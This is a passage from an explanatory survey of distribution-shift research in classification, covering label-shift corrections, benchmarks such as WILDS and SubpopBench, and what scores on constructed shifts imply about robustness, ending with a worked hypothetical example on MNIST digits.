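$$q(y|x,a)\propto p(y|x,a)\,\frac{q(y|a)}{p(y|a)}.$$

For patients whose original probability of disease was 50%, the correction raises it to 60% if they are over 40 and lowers it to 31% if they are younger. The usual correction for class priors would leave them all at 50%, because the overall share of ill people has not changed.

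The new shares are unknown, so their method estimates them from unlabelled data. It extends the iterative procedure of Saerens and colleagues by fitting a regression that predicts the class shares from $a$. They tested it on artificial data and on MIMIC, a collection of medical records from 33,166 intensive-care patients. They drew two datasets from MIMIC: a source dataset in which a disease was equally common in both age groups, and a target dataset in which it was much more common among the older patients.

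The next table gives some of their logistic regression results for chronic lung disease. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on ill and healthy patients. In the target, the share of ill patients was 70 percentage points higher among the older patients than among the younger.

| Method | 5% ill in the source | 20% ill in the source |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50.8% | 58.2% |
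| Maximum-likelihood class-prior correction | 62.6% | 64.1% |
| Sparse joint shift | 60.8% | 85.5% |
| Conditional probability shift | 79.6% | 84.5% |

The new method did far better when the disease was rare in the source, but sparse joint shift did slightly better when the disease was more common. With a neural network in place of logistic regression, sparse joint shift usually had slightly higher balanced accuracy. In all of these tests, the sampling made $p(x|y,a)$ the same in source and target, so although the patients are real, the experiment doesn't show whether the assumption would hold between two hospitals. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave testing the method under small violations of the assumption to future work.

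All of these methods work best if the user knows which features to include. Age and sex are natural candidates in medicine, but a changed questionnaire or a new variant may affect other features. Chen and colleagues' method can search for the features, but in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023), Tasche found inconsistencies in its algorithms. Tasche still regards choosing the features as an open problem when theory doesn't determine them.

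Ilan Ber and Haramaty avoid naming the features by dividing the inputs into regions and estimating the class shares separately in each. This works if the examples of a class within a region become more or less common but otherwise stay the same. They tested it on Israeli health records with eight respiratory conditions, after removing cases from the source according to three symptoms. By their measure, the error in the class shares was 0.31 for the uncorrected classifier, 0.18 for the ordinary confusion-matrix method, and 0.12 when they divided the inputs into five regions and used a confusion matrix built from probabilities. More regions make the assumption easier to satisfy but leave fewer examples in each, so the estimates are noisier.

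Another alternative to a fixed $p(x|y)$ is factorizable joint shift, which requires each example's weight to be the product of one factor for its inputs and one for its class. It covers both covariate shift and class-prior shift, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends its theory beyond a fixed list of classes. But Tasche shows that, with two classes, any share of ill patients strictly between 0% and 100% is compatible with the same unlabelled target data. A researcher would need some target labels, or outside knowledge of the class shares, to choose among them.

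## From a score on a constructed shift to a claim of robustness

When a method beats ERM on merged digits, the result covers those digits, one type of model and one set of mixes. Researchers usually want to conclude more than this, namely that the method will also make fewer errors than ERM when somebody uses it on data that have changed. That conclusion requires at least five premises:

1. The shift in use is of the same kind as the constructed one.
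2. The two shifts are about equally severe.
3. Whoever trains the classifier will know which groups matter.
4. The result doesn't depend on one particular way of grouping the data.
5. If one method ranks above another on the constructed shift, it also does so on the shift in use.

If method rankings always carried over from one shift to another, the other premises would matter much less, because a researcher could compare methods on odd and even digits without knowing what will change in use.

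### The kind of shift

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, covers four kinds of shift, which can occur together in one dataset. Without group labels, the methods consistently raised worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and tended to do harm when the target data contained unseen attributes.

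To find where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues trained the network's features and its final classifier separately. They gave every group equal weight when training one or the other, or every class equal weight where they had no groups. The last two columns show the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Kind of shift | What differs | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
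| Spurious correlation | An irrelevant attribute accompanies a class in the source but not in the target | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are much rarer in the source | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer in the source | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalization | The target has attributes that the source lacks | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A changed mix of digits within the class "odd" is closest to attribute imbalance, where neither change helped much. Success on Waterbirds, whose backgrounds create a spurious correlation, is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a changed mix of digits, and success on the digits is probably weak evidence that it can handle Waterbirds.

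Small gains on unseen subcategories should also be interpreted with caution. In Living-17, the BREEDS task with 17 kinds of animal, all classes are the same size, so weighting them equally changes nothing, and that method matched ERM's worst-group accuracy of 27.7%. Drawing equally often from each class should change almost nothing either, but it scored 31.4%. This 3.7-point difference probably comes from chance or from the random search for training settings, and several other methods' gains on this task were no larger.

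Recorded shifts may not fit neatly into any of these categories. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) observe in *WILDS* that researchers have often retrofitted standard datasets with shifts that are easy to describe but may never occur in use. They count BREEDS among these, because its photographs are real but its split between source and target need not correspond to any change a user would meet. Another of their examples is a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only at night. This setup is artificial, as is a digit reader trained without 9s, because in practice any reasonable training set would include the missing examples.

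Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to choose ten datasets for their own benchmark. The shift had to lower the performance of standard models substantially and reflect a real use, and the training data had to vary enough for a method to learn something about the shift. They then tested several robust methods, including group DRO. Five of the results are below. The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

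| Dataset and what changes | Score | ERM, comparison without the shift | ERM, target | Group DRO, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments: groups that online comments mention | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Camelyon17: hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam: camera location | Macro-averaged F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| FMoW: year and region of satellite images | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
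| Amazon: reviewer | 10th percentile of reviewers' accuracies | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |

Group DRO improved on ERM only on CivilComments, the one dataset of the ten whose target differs from its source only in the mix of groups. The other targets contained new hospitals, cameras and reviewers, which no reweighting of the source could reproduce. These failures are compatible with group DRO's successes on constructed subcategory shifts, but they show that those successes imply little about a new hospital. Much of the gain on CivilComments may also come from simple resampling. Two other methods gained about 10 points there, compared with group DRO's 14, and Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to an implementation that sampled the minority groups more often.

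Shifts can also occur together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target. For 165 of the pairs, they used labelled attributes such as colour, size or hair style to construct a spurious correlation, a rare attribute value, an unseen value, or a combination of these. Combinations were usually harder than single shifts, but spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and adding the others to it barely increased the difficulty.

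A test that changes only one aspect of the data will therefore often understate the errors a classifier makes in use. It can also make the wrong method look best. In RLSbench, many popular adaptation methods helped until the class proportions changed as well.

### How severe the shift is

Researchers choose the size of a shift they construct, and the source data don't show how large the shift will be in deployment. The size matters because robust training usually lowers accuracy somewhat when there is no shift, so it is worth using only if the shift is large enough.

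We can't learn the typical size of a shift from existing collections of recorded shifts either. Koh and colleagues chose datasets whose shifts caused large drops in performance and left out those whose shifts had no appreciable effect. Their results show that some shifts in practice are severe, but not how common such shifts are. A user who expects a mild shift could reasonably prefer ERM.

The drop in accuracy from source to target is an unreliable measure of the shift's severity, because the target may be harder to classify. Suppose a classifier trained on the source scores 90% there and 75% on the target, while one trained on the target scores 80% on it. Only 5 of the 15 points lost come from the mismatch between training and test data. The other 10 would be lost even with training on the target.

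In *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues therefore recommend testing both classifiers on the target. They did this for the task of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, which is harder where the wheat grows more densely. A model trained without images from the target countries scored 49.6% there, compared with 63.3% for one trained on a mixture that included them. The shift thus accounts for a gap of about 14 points, whether or not the target fields are harder.

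The simplest response is to test at several severities of shift. On a benchmark with known subcategories, this takes no extra data, and for a fixed classifier it takes only arithmetic. Some newer datasets, such as the fashion dataset *SHIFT15M* (2021), allow it for other kinds of shift by including several types of adjustable size. Testing across a range of severities shows where one method overtakes another, so a user who can guess the likely size of the shift can choose between them.

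### Who knows the groups

Hu and colleagues used the same groups to train and score their classifiers. Once a classifier is deployed, the groups that matter may have no labels, or nobody may have thought of them. In SubpopBench, methods designed to use group labels, such as group DRO, did much better when the training data included those labels.

Group labels also help researchers decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of making these choices without group labels. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each method lost compared with an ideal choice that used the true groups.

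| Choose the model with the highest | Average loss over six datasets | Loss on CheXpert (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 |

Choosing by the worst class is an improvement that needs only ordinary labels. But all six datasets have two classes, and a weak group affects the choice only if it lowers the accuracy of a whole class. For example, suppose digits are merged into odd and even, and one model has an error of 10% on every digit. Another has an error of 5% on four digits of each parity and 30% on the fifth. Both have an error of 10% on each class, so the rule rates them equally, although their worst-digit errors are 10% and 30%.

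A constructed benchmark suits this problem well because the researcher can hide the labels during training and use them only for scoring, as Sohoni and colleagues did with GEORGE. The researcher can also deliberately supply the wrong groups, for instance by training on pairs of digits and scoring on single digits. If the method keeps most of its advantage, it depends less on the user's guess about the groups.

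### One grouping among many

Ten digits can form two coarse classes of five in 126 ways, and odd against even is one of them. The six kinds of ground in satimage can form two classes of three in ten ways. Hu and colleagues tested only one grouping per dataset, and the friendly and harsh splits in BREEDS later showed how much such choices can matter.

A more recent comparison shows that the type of group can also matter. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests ten methods that use unlabelled target data to predict which of several trained models will be most accurate on the target. These include methods based on the models' confidence and on how often the models agree. The benchmark has 1,444 models and 29 target datasets. Its main measure is the rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the models, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse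 order.

| Target | Average over ten predictors | Predictors above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.746 | 9 |
| NICO++: new backgrounds | 0.705 | 9 |
| iWildCam: new cameras | 0.328 | 0 |
| Camelyon17: new hospital | 0.185 | 2 |
| Waterbirds: worst group | 0.059 | 1 |
| CelebA: worst group | 0.042 | 0 |
| CheXpert: worst group | −0.248 | 1 |

The predictors did badly on the worst groups of the last three datasets in the table. In each dataset, an attribute such as background or sex has a misleading association with the class. Yu and colleagues then made groups without such an association by applying five of the predictors separately to each of the seven categories in PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average correlation for each category was between 0.64 and 0.79.

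A researcher who tested the predictors only on the PACS categories would have concluded that they work well on subgroups, but testing only on Waterbirds would have led to the opposite conclusion. Merged digits resemble the PACS categories here because they have no misleading attribute.

The table's CelebA correlations come from a target of only 180 images, so noise in the measured accuracies would weaken even a good predictor's correlation. But noise can't explain correlations close to −1, such as the −0.96 one predictor reached on Waterbirds. The CIFAR-10 average understates how well the models' order can be predicted, because it includes one predictor that consistently ranked them backwards, at −0.832. Without that predictor, the average is 0.92. On CheXpert, some correlations were positive and others negative, so a user would not know which predictors to reverse.

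### Whether the ranking carries over

The largest early test of this premise, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Its synthetic shifts alter existing images, for example by adding blur or tiny changes meant to fool the model, while its natural shifts use unaltered images from other sources.

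To compare the two, they had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly better on the target, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ to standard models, which predicts accuracy on the target from accuracy on the original test set. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

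$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{target}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\big).$$

One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected by following the original procedure. Among standard models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so their ranking stayed nearly the same. The extra robustness from special training did not carry over. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corrupted images and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes.

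Taori and colleagues tested synthetic shifts that changed pixels rather than regrouping labels. They tested no models trained by distributionally robust optimization, because they knew of none for ImageNet. Their result therefore applies to merged benchmarks only by analogy. The encouraging result about ordinary rankings may not generalize either, because source accuracy was a poor guide to target accuracy in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons between places.

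More recent evidence is mixed. Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helped with one of their constructed shifts tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one kind. They also tested the methods on three recorded shifts from WILDS and report that the results agree with those on the constructed shifts. The published averages only partly support that claim.

| Model | Constructed shifts | Recorded shifts |
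|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| With augmentation, from scratch | 69.8 | 51.2 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| With augmentation, pretrained | 83.7 | 68.3 |
| Vision-language models, no further training | 82.3 | 32.2 |

Augmentation means altering the training images at random, for instance by changing their colours. The table averages the results of four versions of it. For networks trained from scratch, augmentation raised accuracy by 7.4 points on the constructed shifts but lowered it by 2.7 points on the recorded ones, where all four versions did worse than no augmentation. For pretrained networks, it raised accuracy on both kinds of shift.

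The vision-language models, which included CLIP and GPT-4o, did about as well as the pretrained networks on constructed shifts and far worse on recorded ones. The recorded tasks are also harder in themselves, with as many as 182 classes, so the fall from 82% to 32% doesn't measure the effect of a shift. The change in ranking is still a reason not to choose a model by its score on simple constructed tasks. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

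Across the 20 networks and methods that Jeon and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between the two columns of averages is 0.54 with pretraining and 0.29 without it. Rankings on constructed shifts are evidently somewhat informative, but they aren't reliable enough to choose between two methods with similar scores. Both correlations are rough because there are only three recorded datasets.

The predictors in ODP-Bench, which a user with unlabelled target data might use to check the ranking, also rank differently from one shift to another. The predictor based on agreement between models had the highest correlation on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at 0.991, but a correlation of −0.637 on the new hospital in Camelyon17. A user who chose it for its performance on corrupted images would have ranked the hospital models in roughly reverse order.

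Training on larger and more varied data has improved robustness across shifts more reliably than most special training methods. Taori and colleagues found that it was the only change that improved robustness to several natural shifts, although the gains were small and some models trained on huge datasets showed none. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Yang and colleagues also found that larger pretraining datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy. However, such data may already contain the target's subcategories.

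### The case for constructed shifts

Recorded shifts have a serious disadvantage of their own because they usually mix several causes. Hospitals can differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan tissue. If a classifier fails at a new hospital, we can't tell from the score alone which difference was responsible, or whether a method designed for changes in the patient mix worked. Koh and colleagues accept that constructed shifts are better for separating causes, because these shifts isolate one change and allow controlled experiments. They also cite evidence that some lessons from constructed shifts apply to real ones: training on artificially blurred images improves accuracy on photographs that are blurred in reality.

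Constructed shifts also require no new data or labels, and researchers can repeat the test at many severities and give every method the same conditions. For these reasons, researchers continue to create new ones. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to programs that predict the movements of road users. They take about 45,000 driving scenes from an existing dataset and withhold 15% of them from training. Depending on the test, the withheld scenes are the most safety-relevant ones, those with unusual road layouts, or those with the most road users who don't affect the car. Navarro and colleagues argue that the shift they induce is the only difference, because the equipment and data format stay the same.

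This isn't quite true of all three tests. In the test with irrelevant road users, Navarro and colleagues also remove those road users from the withheld scenes, which is a second change. They trained each model only once per test, so chance differences between training runs also affect the results. Even when they split the scenes at random, one model's error on one measure differed by 7% between the two parts. A constructed shift can help a researcher isolate a cause, but careless construction can prevent that.

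Constructed shifts are most persuasive as evidence against a method. Suppose a method's designers claim that it handles any change in the mix of known subcategories, as long as each subcategory looks the same in source and target. On a merged benchmark, both conditions hold by construction. If the method still does no better than ERM, the claim is false for that dataset and model, and the designers cannot reply that an assumption was violated, as they could after a failure on a recorded shift. Hu and colleagues refuted claims for example-robust training in this way.

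A success supports much less, because it shows only that the method can work when its assumptions are true. Repeating the test on more merged benchmarks won't show whether those assumptions are true in a particular hospital.

A failed test can also be misleading. A researcher who had tested group DRO on CelebA only with standard settings would have rejected a useful method. Researchers should tune a method properly and check that the sample is large enough to detect the claimed benefit before they treat a failure as a refutation.

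### What to report

Each premise suggests something that researchers can measure or at least disclose.

| Premise | What to report |
|---|---|
| The kind of shift is the same | Which shares change, what stays fixed, and a situation in which this could happen |
| The severity is similar | Errors for each subcategory, and results from no shift up to the worst one |
| The user knows the groups | Results with missing or wrong groups, and how the researcher chose the settings |
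| The grouping doesn't matter | Results for several groupings, chosen before seeing any scores |
| The ranking carries over | At least one recorded shift, with a comparison model trained partly on target data |

Error rates for each subcategory are the most useful results to report, because readers can use them to calculate a fixed classifier's error on any mix of those subcategories. They should be accompanied by the number of different test images in each subcategory.

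A fair comparison also needs strong baselines. One should resample the groups equally, and another should be a more flexible model trained by ERM, in case the original model's weakness comes from underfitting.

Researchers should report a classifier's accuracy as well as how much of it is lost under the shift. Navarro and colleagues do this with separate scores for quality and stability. Their simplest model ignores the map and all other road users. In the test with irrelevant road users, its stability score was 0.954, higher than those of three of the four serious models. But its quality score was 1.0, while theirs were between 1.9 and 3.1, so it was stable mainly because its performance was too low to fall much.

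Worst-group accuracy can also mislead. Yang and colleagues found that it often rises as worst-class precision falls. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct. Suppose 2% of patients are ill, and a classifier detects half of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the healthy. A second classifier detects 80% of the ill but wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. If the ill and the healthy are the two groups, worst-group accuracy is 50% for the first classifier and 80% for the second. But precision falls from about 51% to 14%, so about six of every seven patients the second classifier flags are healthy. Whether the second classifier is better depends on what happens to patients after they are flagged.

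### A claim about odd and even digits

A hypothetical paper introduces method A, a form of group-robust training. The researchers train linear models to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones and find that 5s and 8s are the hardest. Method A reduces the error on these two digits from 24% to 18%, and they conclude that A makes classifiers robust to distribution shift. The first two columns below give the full invented results, and the third adds results for a small neural network.

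| Error | Linear model, ERM | Linear model, method A | Small neural network, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5s and 8s | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| The other eight digits | 9% | 14% | 1.5% |
| All digits equally common | 12% | 14.8% | 2% |

The test set has nearly 2,000 images of 5s and 8s, so the six-point improvement is too large to be chance. But A has a higher error when all digits are equally common. If $s$ is the share of 5s and 8s in the target, the two linear models have equal errors when

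$$9+15s=14+4s,$$

which gives $s\approx 0.45$. Method A is the better choice only if the share of these digits rises from 20% to more than 45%. The researchers would have to say where that might happen. A form on which people mostly write the same few codes is one possibility.

The neural network has a lower error than either linear model on both groups of digits, and therefore on any mix of them. Applying A to the network might reduce its error on 5s and 8s from 4% to 3.5%. With this many images, each of those error rates has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the researchers would need more test images or a closer comparison of the network's mistakes with and without A to show that A helps.

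Next, they could repeat the experiment on 20 of the 126 possible groupings, drawn at random. If A lowers the error on the hardest digits in 17 of them, the benefit isn't limited to odd and even numbers. They could also train A with the digits as groups and score it on upright and slanted handwriting. If it does no better than ERM on the slanted images, users who expect a change of writers have no reason to prefer it.

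The recorded shift should be one that a digit reader could plausibly encounter, such as forms from another country or a later year. Researchers often train on MNIST and test on SVHN, a collection of numbers photographed in the street, but Koh and colleagues cite this as a more drastic shift than most users would face. A's failure on SVHN would be little evidence of how it would do on new forms.

Without a recorded test, the evidence supports a narrower claim. For a linear model with digits as known groups, method A has a lower error than ERM when 5s and 8s make up more than about 45% of the images, and a higher error when they make up less. A small neural network trained by ERM does better than both.
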